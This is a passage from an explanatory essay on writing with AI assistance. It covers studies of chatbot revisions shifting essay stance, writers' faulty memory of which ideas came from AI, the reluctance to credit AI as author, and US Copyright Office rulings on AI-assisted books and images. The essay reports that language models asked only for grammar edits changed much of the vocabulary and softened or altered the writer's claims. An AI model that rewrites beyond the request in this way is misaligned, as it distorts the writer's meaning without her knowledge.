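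Ericsson and Simon warned that asking people for reasons can change how they think. That is a drawback in an interview meant to find out how someone normally writes, but here the purpose was to change how the students thought. The warning also applies to the students' comments, which may not give the real reasons for their decisions.

These results may not carry over to autocomplete. The students had finished their drafts and were looking at a list of advice, half of it deliberately bad, which is far more bad advice than an ordinary assistant would give. A writer who had to justify every half-sentence she accepted would probably turn autocomplete off. The experiment also measured only what students accepted. Writing a reason might not reduce the influence of a suggestion that a writer rejects, and could even increase it, because she has to think about the idea long enough to explain what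 is wrong with it.

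## Revision by a model and the stance of the essay

In the experiments with opinionated autocomplete, the assistants changed essays because researchers had instructed them to take a side. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, but it may still return a draft or revision that argues something different from what the writer meant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in essays that people wrote with a chatbot, older essays that models revised, and peer reviews for a scientific conference.

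### Essays about money and happiness

The researchers paid 100 native English speakers in the United States $8 each to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write alone and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked.

In a pilot with eight people, some writers had the model produce most of the essay and others barely used it. The researchers therefore divided the 55 participants into two groups before analysing the results. The 28 light users said the model had generated less than 40% of their text, and the researchers checked this against the transcripts. The other 27 were heavy users.

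GPT-4o then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so the share of neutral essays could have been 10% among people who wrote alone and 17% among heavy users, or 40% and 68%. If the published significance test compared these shares, its result (*t* = 2.44, *p* = 0.017) implies roughly 42% and 71%.

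Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice. The published statistics imply a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations for creativity and a very large gap of about 1.4 for voice. Heavy users' essays fit this impression, as they had about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

Even so, heavy users were not significantly less satisfied with their essays than people who wrote alone. Abdulhai and colleagues call this a paradox, but with groups of 27 and 45, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation could easily go undetected. People paid to write about a set question may also be content with a competent essay that doesn't sound like them.

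### Heavy use was a choice

Writers were randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but they chose how much to rely on it. The comparison therefore has the same weakness as the one involving writers who rejected every autocomplete suggestion. People without a firm view about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The paper says heavy use "results in" more neutral essays, which may be true, but this comparison can't establish it.

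Comparing all 55 people who had the chatbot with all 45 who did not would avoid the problem. If the light users were neutral as often as the people who wrote alone, about 56% of the chatbot group would be neutral, compared with 42% of the others, and a gap of that size could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.15). The comparison would also measure the effect of offering people a chatbot, which is smaller than the effect of relying on one. To measure that second effect, researchers could randomly assign some people to start from a draft by the model.

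The experiment also can't show whether the neutral essays misrepresented their writers. The survey before the task asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not about money and happiness. Two of the published transcripts show why this matters:

- One heavy user asked for an introduction arguing that people need money for basic needs but that money alone cannot bring true happiness. The paper presents the finished essay as a neutral one, but the writer had chosen its thesis.
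- Another asked for an "objective" opening, then for a more "subjective" paragraph, and finally told the model to reach a conclusion. The model concluded that the relationship between money and happiness is "multifaceted". This writer never stated a view in the chat, so the position came from the model, but it may not have replaced one the writer already held.

### Revising essays from 2021

A person who has a model write her whole essay may not care much what it argues. Someone who has finished a draft and only wants help revising it probably does. To study this, Abdulhai and colleagues used a collection of essays by 86 university students, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The comparison worked as follows:

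1. Each student wrote a first draft of a newspaper opinion piece for or against self-driving cars.
2. An expert commented on the draft, including its wording, claims and evidence.
3. The student wrote a second draft.
4. Years later, the researchers gave the first draft to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. They asked each model for a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar edit, a completed essay and an expanded one, both with and without the expert's comments.
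5. They compared the models' versions with the student's own second draft.

This design provides versions of the same essay revised with and without AI, which most studies lack. But the students never saw the models' versions and might have rejected many of the changes. The results therefore show what models return when asked for a revision, which may differ from what a careful writer would keep.

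To compare meaning, the researchers converted each draft into an embedding and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved the essays further, mostly in the same direction, into an area of the plot that contained no student essays.

Some of this movement probably reflects style, because embeddings capture tone and formality as well as argument. In the general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used far more adjectives. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a much larger analysis of more than 880,000 texts, in which Zhivar Sourati and colleagues found that language models made writing styles more similar without changing the overall meaning. Both findings could be right, since an essay can keep its subject and most of its points while its conclusion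 weakens.

### What happened to grammar edits

The researchers measured changes in vocabulary with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often two texts use each word. Let *P*(*w*) be the frequency of word *w* in the first draft, *Q*(*w*) its frequency in the revision, and *M*(*w*) the average of the two:

JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*w*) log [*P*(*w*) / *M*(*w*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*w*) log [*Q*(*w*) / *M*(*w*)]

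The result is 0 if both texts use every word equally often, and it increases as their vocabularies diverge. The students' second drafts mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. These are the models' averages for two of the instructions:

| Instruction | Expert's comments included | Claude Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar edit | No | 0.189 | 0.252 | 0.284 |
| Grammar edit | Yes | 0.320 | 0.375 | 0.479 |
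| Minimal edit | Yes | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.616 |

When the models had only the essay, their grammar edits changed about as much vocabulary as the students changed in a full revision, which is a lot for a grammar edit. The models changed considerably more when they also had the expert's comments, but those comments often concerned the argument. Advice about evidence gives a model some reason to change the content, even when it is asked to fix the grammar.

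The wording of the requests also matters. For a grammar edit, the researchers told the models to "revise this essay for grammar", without telling them to leave everything else alone. Their "minimal" instruction was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so the large changes in the last row are to be expected. Without the expert's comments, GPT-5 mini shifted the meaning by an average of 0.240 on the researchers' measure under this instruction, compared with 0.051 for grammar.

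The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that models do more than correct grammar when the request leaves them room to, and much more when the request comes with advice about content. This is narrower than the abstract's claim that models significantly change the meaning even when asked only for grammar edits. A stricter request might have worked better, but the researchers did not try one.

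### Did the essays change sides?

The researchers counted stances in the essays about money but relied on examples for the revised essays about cars. In one of the car essays, a student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed "perhaps" from the second. The edited sentence therefore combined a reason in favour of the cars with a firmer conclusion against them.

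Abdulhai and colleagues believe that the models tend to push essays towards supporting self-driving cars. Other examples in their paper don't fit this very well. GPT-5 mini produced five versions of a sceptical student's essay, all of which still argued against adopting the cars quickly. Several of its revisions added the same kind of compromise, such as cautious testing, regulation or gradual adoption. Such compromises could look like a move towards support in a hostile essay and away from it in an enthusiastic one.

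Another student's essay shows why the human second drafts are important. The first draft discussed both sides and ended by saying that the student was wary of self-driving cars and would not buy one. In the second draft, the student argued that society should not popularise them at all. GPT-5 mini's general revision of the same first draft kept the refusal to buy one but supported "continued development and careful integration" of the technology. The student and the model moved the essay in opposite directions. Without the student's second draft, a reader might have assumed that the student would keep the original position.

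### Peer reviews

People might be more careful when the text affects someone's career. To test this, Abdulhai and colleagues examined about 18,000 reviews submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose about 9,000 papers, each with one review that a detector classed as human-written and one it classed as AI-generated.

The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The gap of 0.3 is much smaller than the "full point" the abstract reports. The human reviews listed poor clarity among the main weaknesses more often (about 14% of them, compared with 6% of the AI-generated ones). The concern that a method might not scale was about twice as common in the AI-generated reviews.

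Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for the paper's quality but not for differences between the reviewers. Those who used a model chose to do so and may have been more lenient anyway. A reviewer could also decide on the score herself and have a model write only the explanation.

### Similarity to a suggestion

Researchers can also look for influence by measuring how closely a text resembles what the AI suggested. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* did this in an experiment with 47 people and two tasks based on a short story by O. Henry. In one task, participants judged whether a character had been wise to keep a twenty-year-old appointment, and the AI suggested a complete answer. In the other, they rewrote the final scene from a different character's point of view, and the AI suggested a five-part outline. Each person received the suggestion for only one task.

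The researchers compared every response with the suggestion for that task, whether or not the writer had seen it. They used four measures:

- **Lexical:** the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either.
- **Structural:** how similar the texts are once software has reduced each word to its dictionary form and labelled its part of speech. This also depends heavily on shared vocabulary.
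- **Semantic:** the cosine similarity of the texts' embeddings.
- **Sentiment:** how far the texts agree in being positive, negative or neutral about particular aspects of the story.

The table shows how much higher the scores were, in standard deviations, when people had seen the suggestion. The overall column uses the standard deviation of each person's change between tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

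| Measure | Overall | Complete answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 0.29 | 0.90* | 0.16 |
| Structural | 0.33* | 0.69* | 0.25 |
| Semantic | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Sentiment | 0.44* | 0.95* | 0.70* |

The asterisks mark differences with a *p*-value below 0.05. The overall lexical result had a *p*-value of 0.050, right on the threshold. The researchers treat all of these tests as exploratory because they made many comparisons using data from few people.

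The complete answer had much clearer effects on wording than the outline did. This could be because it offered more sentences to borrow, or because people approach literary analysis differently from fiction. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the complete answer was always paired with the analysis and the outline with the scene.

Random assignment makes these differences reasonable evidence that the suggestions influenced people on average. A similarity score for one person is much weaker evidence that the suggestions influenced that person. Even with an effect size of 0.90, if we randomly picked one writer who had seen the complete answer and one who hadn't, the first would share more vocabulary with it only about 74% of the time. Much of the resemblance also comes from the shared writing task.

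In ordinary use, a writer can also influence the chatbot's text. If she pastes in her draft and asks the chatbot to polish it, the reply will resemble her final essay partly because the chatbot copied from her. A reader could tell this only from the order of events, which a process log or chat transcript can show.

Low similarity doesn't prove that a writer was uninfluenced either. Of the 23 people who received the outline, 22 said they had used it, compared with 15 of the 24 who received the complete answer. Yet the outline affected wording less, presumably because people followed its plan in their own words.

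### Comparing stances before and after

None of these similarity measures can tell whether a revision changed a text's position. The sceptical student's essay on cars, for example, concluded that "self-driving cars will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". The student left this sentence unchanged in the second draft. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit altered it in four places, although it contained no grammatical errors:

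| Student's draft | Grammar edit | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "In general" | "On balance" | Suggests that the writer has weighed both sides |
| "will be" | "are likely to be" | Less certain |
| "to society" | (removed) | No longer says who is hindered |
| (no time limit) | "in the near term" | Allows that the cars may be a help later |

The two versions share 12 of their 22 distinct words, so the lexical measure gives 0.55. If the model had instead swapped "hindrance" and "help", the sentence would have claimed the opposite, but the lexical score would have been a perfect 1 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence 0.

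Detecting a change of position therefore requires a direct comparison of stances. A writer and her editor, or a researcher, could do this in five steps:

1. Before using the assistant, the writer answers the essay's question on a scale and notes how certain she is and any conditions she would add.
2. She saves her unassisted draft and every later version.
3. Readers who don't know which version is which rate the stance of each, and mark the sentences responsible for any difference.
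4. The writer sees the two versions of those sentences in random order, without labels, and chooses the one that expresses her view. She can also reject both.
5. She answers the original question again.

Suppose the sceptical student began by strongly opposing self-driving cars, and readers judged the edited essay to be milder. The student's answers would then help to explain the change:

| Sentence the student chooses | Student's view afterwards | Most likely explanation |
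|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | The model changed the essay's stance but not the student's |
| Edited | Unchanged | The student accepts the qualifications, or did not notice them |
| Edited | Milder | The student's view moved, possibly because of the edit |

The last row is the hardest to interpret, because the student could have become less hostile by thinking about the subject for longer. Ruling that out would require a group of writers randomly assigned to revise without the model. Asking writers for their view in advance may also make them more likely to defend it, but the 2023 autocomplete experiment suggests that their later memory of that view may be unreliable.

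If the student prefers the edited sentence, the edit may even be an improvement. The student may have been thinking only of the next few years when calling the cars a hindrance. If so, "in the near term" states that view more accurately than the original.

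## What writers remember about who wrote what

Writers rely on memory to say which parts of a text are theirs, so they can be honest and still be wrong. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens. They had people produce ideas and sentences with and without a chatbot, then asked them a week later where each one had come from.

### Memories have no labels

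Psychologists distinguish between remembering something (item memory) and remembering where it came from (source memory). Someone can remember a joke perfectly but not who told it. According to the leading theory, the source monitoring framework, memories carry no label of their origin, so people infer it from whatever else they remember. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and therefore attributes it to the radio.

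Memories of our own ideas usually include some of the effort of thinking of them, while memories of other people's ideas include more sights, sounds and circumstances. These clues to an idea's source are weaker when it comes from a chatbot. The chatbot's text appears on the same screen as the writer's own, on the same subject and often in a similar style, and the writer may think hard while choosing or editing it. Without good clues, people judge who wrote something by how familiar it feels or how easy it is to read. Chatbot prose is very easy to read, so people can mistake it for their own.

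People mistook each other's ideas for their own long before chatbots existed. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had groups of four students take turns suggesting new uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. The students then wrote improvements to some of the ideas and pictured others. A week later, they tried to recall only their own ideas. On average, they claimed 1.4 of every twelve ideas by other students that they had improved, 0.5 of every twelve they had pictured and 0.3 of every twelve they had not returned to.

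Students were just as likely to mistake an idea they had improved for their own whether they had improved it for their own use or for an older person's, so the mistake did not come from making the idea more personal. Perfect and Stark think it happens because improving an idea feels like coming up with one, and people later confuse the two. In earlier experiments, people made the mistake even when they could earn money by avoiding it. A writer who develops a chatbot's idea in her own words is doing much the same thing as these students.

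### Forty ideas, a week later

Zindulka and colleagues preregistered their experiment and ran it online with 184 people in the United States and Britain. The chatbot used GPT-4.1 mini. The procedure had three steps:

1. Each person worked on eight problems, such as plastic in the oceans or how to share out a group essay, and gave five ideas for each in a few keywords. The chatbot was available for every other problem.
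2. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, with the chatbot available for every other sentence.
3. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 that they had never seen. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how confident they were.

The experiment included all four combinations of human and AI work. The software decided when the chatbot was available, so the results do not depend on who chose to use it. When it was available, participants had to paste in its text and could edit that text only by deleting parts of it. Fewer than 10% of participants guessed beforehand that the second session would test their memory.

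The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. "Chatbot" means that the person used the chatbot for that step.

| Idea | Sentence | Named the idea's source correctly | Named the sentence's source correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

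Zindulka and colleagues report that, compared with all-human work, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 95% lower when the chatbot had the idea and the person wrote the sentence. The odds were 86% lower when the person had the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence.

When accuracy starts high, the odds of being right fall much faster than the percentage of right answers, so these figures don't mean that people were almost always wrong. Suppose someone gets 95 answers out of 100 right one week and 80 the next. Her odds of being right fall by 79%, from 95:5 (19) to 80:20 (4), but her accuracy falls by only 15 percentage points.

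In the experiment, the odds that people correctly remembered the source were about 12 to 1 for all-human work. They fell to about 0.6 to 1 for chatbot ideas that people had written up themselves, and to about 1.8 to 1 for people's own ideas that the chatbot had written up. In percentage points, accuracy fell by 55 and 28. Accuracy for the chatbot ideas was 37.7%, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin, and people claimed more than six in ten of those ideas as their own.

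Across all their work, people named the right source for 65.8% of ideas and 72.8% of sentences. The figure for sentences is lower than all four estimates in the table, probably because it counts unrecognised sentences as errors. People recognised about 98% of the sentences from work done without the chatbot and 88% of those from work done with it throughout. They also falsely remembered 39% of the unseen sentences about problems they had worked on, even though each sentence contained a distinctive name, such as "AquaClean" for a genetically modified kelp.

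Some of the errors may be disagreements about what counts as AI support. If the chatbot listed an idea that a participant already had in mind, and she pasted it in, she could reasonably say she had thought of it herself. But such cases would have to be extremely common to explain a result of 37.7%.

### Remembering, guessing and inferring

Someone who has forgotten where an idea came from will still be right about half the time by guessing. To separate memory from guesswork, the researchers fitted a second model. Let *s* be the probability that a person remembers the source of something she recognises, and *g* the probability that she guesses "AI" if she does not. Her chances of being right are then:

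P(correct | made with AI) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*g*

P(correct | made alone) = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *g*)

People remembered the source of about two in five ideas (*s* = 0.39), and when they guessed, they leaned towards themselves (*g* = 0.43, the chance of guessing AI). This gives correct attributions for 65% of AI ideas and 74% of people's own. They remembered the source of sentences more often (*s* = 0.62), and their guesses leaned towards AI (*g* = 0.60), which gives correct attributions for 85% of AI sentences and 77% of people's own.

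One likely reason for the difference is that participants saw the sentences again but not the ideas. An idea recalled from memory feels like one's own, whereas a polished sentence on a screen may look like a chatbot's work. Fifty-eight percent of participants said that style, including whether the English was British or American, had helped them decide.

Zindulka and colleagues argue that participants must have relied mainly on memory, because people in other experiments who tried to recognise AI text from style alone were right only 50–55% of the time. This comparison is not very convincing, since most people would find it easier to distinguish a chatbot's writing from their own than from a stranger's.

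The model also averages over the four combinations, so it cannot explain why people did so much worse when the idea and the sentence came from different sources. People who had forgotten where an idea came from may have given it the same source as the sentence in front of them. If they had always done this, they would have been right about an idea from a different source only when they were wrong about the sentence, which was about 20% of the time. They scored 37.7% and 64.0% in the two combinations where the sources differed, so they must have remembered something about the ideas, but they may still have used this shortcut often.

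If so, the researchers' advice to use AI for everything or for nothing is less useful than it seems. A writer who uses the chatbot for both steps might answer more accurately without remembering any better, because the shortcut happens to give the right answer.

### Confidence

People's confidence fell much less than their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence about an idea's source was 85 for all-human work and 80 for chatbot ideas they had written up themselves, but their accuracy was 55 points lower for the chatbot ideas. For those ideas, confidence barely predicted whether an answer was right. It was a somewhat better predictor for sentences.

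At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had named correctly. They overestimated by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences, so a person who scored 50% on ideas would typically have guessed 56%. The comparison is slightly inexact because the scores also gave credit for rejecting unseen sentences, which participants may not have considered when estimating. People who thought they had done well on ideas did not reliably score higher than the others.

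### Signing a ghostwritten postcard

A writer can also remember that a chatbot wrote something and still put only her own name on it. Draxler, Werner and colleagues studied this in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023), using postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. In their first experiment, 30 people each produced four postcards. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of a draft by GPT-3, chose one of three drafts, and accepted another unchanged. They then posted all four on a website that had a blank field for the author.

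When the researchers asked whom each text should belong to, on a scale from "me" to "AI", participants leaned towards the AI for all three kinds of generated postcard. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author, alone or alongside a person, and most of the others gave only their own name. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. The effect did not seem to depend on whether the researchers had trained the model on the participant's own writing.

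In a second experiment, 96 people received two finished postcards. The researchers told them that an AI had written one and a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written the other, but GPT-3 had written both. This time, participants chose authors from a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Human", "Sasha" and their own name. 71 participants (74%) credited the AI for the postcard they believed it had written, and 79 (82%) credited the human ghostwriter for the other.

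The menu probably accounts for much of the rise from about 20% to 74%, since a blank field marked "author" does not suggest that software is a possible answer. Other differences may also have contributed; for example, nobody in the second experiment could edit the text. Either way, the large change means the ghostwriter effect is not a fixed reluctance to credit AI.

Draxler and colleagues also conclude that people credit human ghostwriters more readily than AI. This is much less certain, because the gap is only eight people and the published test statistic cannot be right. They report a value of 31.92 for McNemar's test, but a gap of eight people can produce a value of 8 at most. The correct value could be statistically significant or well within what chance would produce, depending on how many people credited one ghostwriter but not the other.

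The participants' reasons suggest that most who left the AI out did so deliberately. Several described it as a tool, and one pointed out that nobody mentions using Word. Another thought readers would take offence at a message the sender "couldn't be bothered" to write. The postcards described an imaginary trip and weren't sent to anyone, so people might behave differently with a job application or an essay.

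### What makes a text feel like one's own

Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", regardless of who legally owns it. In the postcard experiments, this feeling was only weakly related to whom people named as the author (*r* = 0.24 for the AI postcard), so a byline is poor evidence of how the writer felt about the text.

The amount of AI text in a document does not reliably predict how much ownership the writer feels either. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 176 people wrote an email alone, then a proposal and a cover letter with sentence-by-sentence suggestions, in varying order. They felt less ownership of the two assisted documents than of the email, by 1.03 and 0.85 points on a 7-point scale, although they had asked for every suggestion. Part of this difference could come from the documents, since a person may feel differently about a proposal for an invented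 project than about an email.

A randomised comparison in the same experiment avoids this problem. Half the participants received suggestions that imitated a sample of their own writing. They used about 5 percentage points more AI text than the others but felt 0.43 points more ownership. Writers may thus find suggestions that sound like them easier to accept and to regard as their own. Such suggestions could also make it harder to remember later which sentences were suggested, but the experiment did not test this.

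Who writes first also seems to matter. For *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people who had used an AI tool to answer posts from online mental health communities. The tool could draft a complete reply or suggest changes to one the person had written. A participant who preferred to write first and then ask for improvements described the work as a "50-50 effort". Two others felt they were mostly cleaning up the AI's text, and one of them said that writing something first might have helped.

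The researchers conclude that ownership depended more on who started and directed the writing than on how much of the text came from the AI. This fits the postcard experiment, in which people who felt more in control also felt more ownership. In that experiment, changing up to 30 words of a finished draft did not reliably make it feel more their own than accepting it unchanged. The interview evidence is limited because all 15 participants were at least open to AI help, while other members of these communities had objected to the idea, and each session lasted only about an hour.

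Felt ownership and source memory could therefore conflict. A writer who starts with a chatbot's idea may feel that day that the piece is not really hers. But if she then writes it up in her own words, she does what made people most likely to claim a chatbot's idea as their own a week later.

### Honest mistakes in both directions

The memory experiment roughly indicates how accurate an honest writer's account would be. Suppose she has 40 ideas, ten from each of the four combinations, recognises them all, and makes errors at the estimated rates.

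| Idea | Sentence | Ideas she credits to herself | Ideas she credits to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers | Hers | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Chatbot's | Hers | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Hers | Chatbot's | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot's | Chatbot's | 2.1 | 7.9 |

The writer credits herself with about eight of the chatbot's 20 ideas and credits the chatbot with about four of her own 20. She would say that 16 ideas came from AI, which is close to the true 20, but she would be wrong about the source of nearly 13 of the 40 ideas. Her account is therefore better evidence of roughly how much she used the chatbot than of where any one idea came from. This is a problem for rules that require writers to disclose AI use long afterwards, and a reason to use tools that record the source of each idea.

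A false statement about AI use may therefore be an honest mistake. A student may tell her teacher that an idea in last week's essay was her own, and sincerely remember it that way, even though the chat history contradicts her. Sounding certain would not be evidence that she was lying. An admission can also be mistaken. A student who had her own idea and let a chatbot phrase it might later tell the teacher that the idea came from AI.

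However, a student facing a penalty has a reason to lie, unlike the people in the experiment. Her credibility also depends on what she says she has forgotten. It is easy to believe that she forgot who first suggested a three-word idea. But when people had used the chatbot for both the idea and the sentence, they correctly named the sentence's source 89% of the time, so a student who says she forgot that a chatbot wrote her whole essay is much less credible.

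## Copyright in a book written with ChatGPT

Anyone registering a book with the U.S. Copyright Office has to state which parts are their own work, so an author who used a chatbot has much the same task as the people in the memory experiment. In October 2023, Elisa Shupe, a retired US Army veteran, applied to register *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, a self-published novel she had written with extensive help from ChatGPT. Six months later, the Office recognised her as the author of the book's arrangement but not of its sentences.

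### The claim, the refusal and the appeal

The Office generally requires applicants to exclude machine-generated material, and Shupe hoped to overturn that policy. "I fired a nuke at the US Copyright Office this morning," she told the journalist whose account appears in *Author Granted Copyright Over Book With AI Generated Text With a Twist*. The Office refused the application a week later, a decision that Klemchuk's *Ai-Created Book Wins Copyright, but There's a Catch* attributes to the same policy.

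Shupe appealed in January 2024. According to The Decoder's *US Copyright Office grants partial copyright for book written with ChatGPT's help*, she argued that she had disabilities, including cognitive impairments, and could finish the book only with ChatGPT, which she compared to an amputee's prosthesis. Hogan Lovells' *Windows into the future* reports that she also described long hours of drafting and prompting, and said she had modified nearly every sentence.

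In April 2024, the Copyright Office registered Shupe's "selection, coordination, and arrangement of text generated by artificial intelligence". The registration does not cover the text itself, according to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*. Shupe did not need the disability argument to obtain this registration, because anyone who arranges generated text creatively can claim copyright in the arrangement.

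Shupe can therefore object if someone republishes her novel, but not if someone copies a sentence. It is less clear how long a passage someone could copy. The Copyright Office generally won't register an arrangement of only two or three elements, so copying two or three sentences is presumably safe, but copying a chapter with its sentences in order probably isn't.

It is also odd to credit an arrangement entirely to the person, because ChatGPT has already ordered the sentences in any paragraph it returns. The order is Shupe's only where she cut, moved or combined sentences, or decided where the paragraph belonged in the book.

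Her edits might have given her broader protection than this, since the Office protects creative changes to generated text, but perhaps most of them were small. Changing a word or two in a sentence may add too little to count as authorship, while thousands of decisions about what to keep and where to put it would easily be enough.

The Office had made a similar decision in February 2023 about a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*. It protected the human-written text and the arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual pictures, which came from the image generator Midjourney. An older precedent, cited in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023), is even closer to Shupe's case. It involved a book whose words supposedly came from spiritual beings. A federal appeals court held that copyright could cover the book only if people had selected and arranged the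 revelations.

### What counts as human authorship

The U.S. Copyright Office explained its general approach in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (January 2025). Copyright protects expression, the particular form someone gives to an idea, and leaves the idea free for others to use. The author is the person who turns the idea into that form. She needs to show only a little creativity, but hard work alone is not enough.

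Using a machine does not disqualify her. In 1884, the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph because the photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and evoked the expression he wanted. In a text that someone produced partly with AI, copyright can cover:

- her own writing, if it remains perceptible in the result
- her creative selection, coordination or arrangement of the material, including generated material
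- her creative changes to generated material

Asking a model for ideas or a preliminary outline, then writing the text herself, does not reduce her copyright at all.

### Why the Office considers prompts insufficient

Under this approach, a person who writes only prompts gets no copyright in the output, however detailed the prompts are. The Office based this conclusion partly on disputes between people. In one, a charity commissioned a sculpture and gave the artist detailed suggestions, which a court treated as ideas that copyright does not protect. In another, a man who told a printer exactly how to combine a set of maps was the author, because the printer only had to carry out his instructions mechanically.

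The Office thinks prompting is closer to commissioning the sculpture. To show why, it prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with more than a dozen further instructions about weather, lighting and style. Gemini produced the cat and the pipe but left out the "highly detailed wood" that the prompt requested. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so Gemini filled in those details, and it also added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different picture the next time.

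Revising the prompt many times doesn't change the Office's view. It compares each new attempt to rolling the dice again, and regards choosing the best result as accepting the machine's expression rather than creating one's own. The Office said this conclusion applies to the technology available at the time and might change if users gained enough control over the output.

### A person's own work in the output

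Copyright protects more of the output when a person gives the model their own work to build on. For *Rose Enigma*, an artist gave an image generator a pencil-like line drawing of a masked face with roses and a prompt asking for a photorealistic cyborg. The resulting image kept the outline of the mask, the position of the features and the arrangement of the stems. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the parts of the artist's drawing that remained "clearly perceptible" in the image, but excluded the realistic skin, petals and lighting.

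It refused another applicant who had used software to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph. The photograph was a human work too, but the output did not clearly show what the applicant had contributed.

For text, the Office gives the example of a writer who uploads a first-person story and has a model put it in the third person. Most of her sentences would remain, with different pronouns. A heavier rewrite would be harder to judge, because a writer's phrasing is more difficult to separate from a model's than a pencil outline is from its shading.

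### What an applicant has to disclaim

If a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, the applicant must disclose it, briefly describe her own contribution, and exclude the rest from her claim. *(Hu)Man VS. Machine* (2026) points out that she must do this even when her own work is visible in the output. The description can be just a few words. The U.S. Copyright Office's court brief, *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), gives "new artwork" and "some preexisting material" as examples of adequate descriptions.

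Copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work, whether or not she registers it. But registration lets American owners enforce their rights in court, and courts presume that the contents of a registration certificate are correct. Courts and other writers can see from the disclaimer which parts of the book the presumption covers.

Copyright registration relies heavily on applicants' honesty. The Office examines about half a million applications a year, mostly from the information that applicants provide. A court has invalidated a registration because the owner knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material. An honest mistake about who wrote what is presumably less serious. People in the memory experiment were better at remembering who had written a sentence than who had thought of an idea.

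### Three writers

Suppose three women each produce an essay about a town that has closed its swimming pool. The rule would probably apply to them as follows:

| How she worked | What she can claim | What she has to disclaim | Evidence she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| She edited a generated draft | Her substantial rewriting, and any creative cutting or reordering | The remaining generated text | The model's draft, her final version and ideally the edits in between |
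| A model polished her draft | Her expression that remains perceptible | The model's new wording, if more than trivial | Her draft from before the polish, and the polished version |
| She supplied a detailed outline | Any of her own expression that appears in the essay | The rest | The outline, a record that she wrote it, and the model's output |

The editor starts with a generated sentence: "The pool closed in June, leaving many residents disappointed." If she changes "disappointed" to "upset", she adds almost nothing that copyright could protect. If she replaces the second half with "and by July the boys were jumping off the railway bridge", those words are hers. She can show this by comparing the two versions, as examiners requested in a dispute over a Midjourney picture. A keystroke log or tracked changes would help her prove that she made the edits herself.

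The woman with her own draft has written, "By July the boys was jumping off the railway bridge, and my mother counted heads at supper." If the model changes only "was" to "were", it has assisted her and she has nothing to disclaim. If it instead returns "By midsummer, local youths had begun leaping from the bridge, to the concern of many families," the facts are mostly hers, but the sentence omits her mother and keeps very little of her expression. She may still have a claim to the essay's structure if the model kept it. Abdulhai and colleagues found that even grammar edits could change a lot of vocabulary, so she should save her draft before asking for a grammar edit.

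The third woman tells the model to begin with the closure, move to the bridge, describe a near-drowning and end by blaming the council. She decided the subject, order and stance, but these are mostly ideas, and the model wrote the sentences. Her outline may have its own copyright if it is creative enough, and any sentence the model copied from it into the essay would also be hers. Daniel Gervais, a law professor who commented on the Office's inquiry, accepted that an exceptional prompt could express an idea so specifically that the person's creative choices are visible in the result. She would need to show what those choices were, and that she had not copied the outline from another chatbot.

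If she instead asked a model for the outline and wrote the essay herself, she could claim the whole text. She would have contributed fewer of the ideas but far more of the expression.

### Expression, ideas and influence

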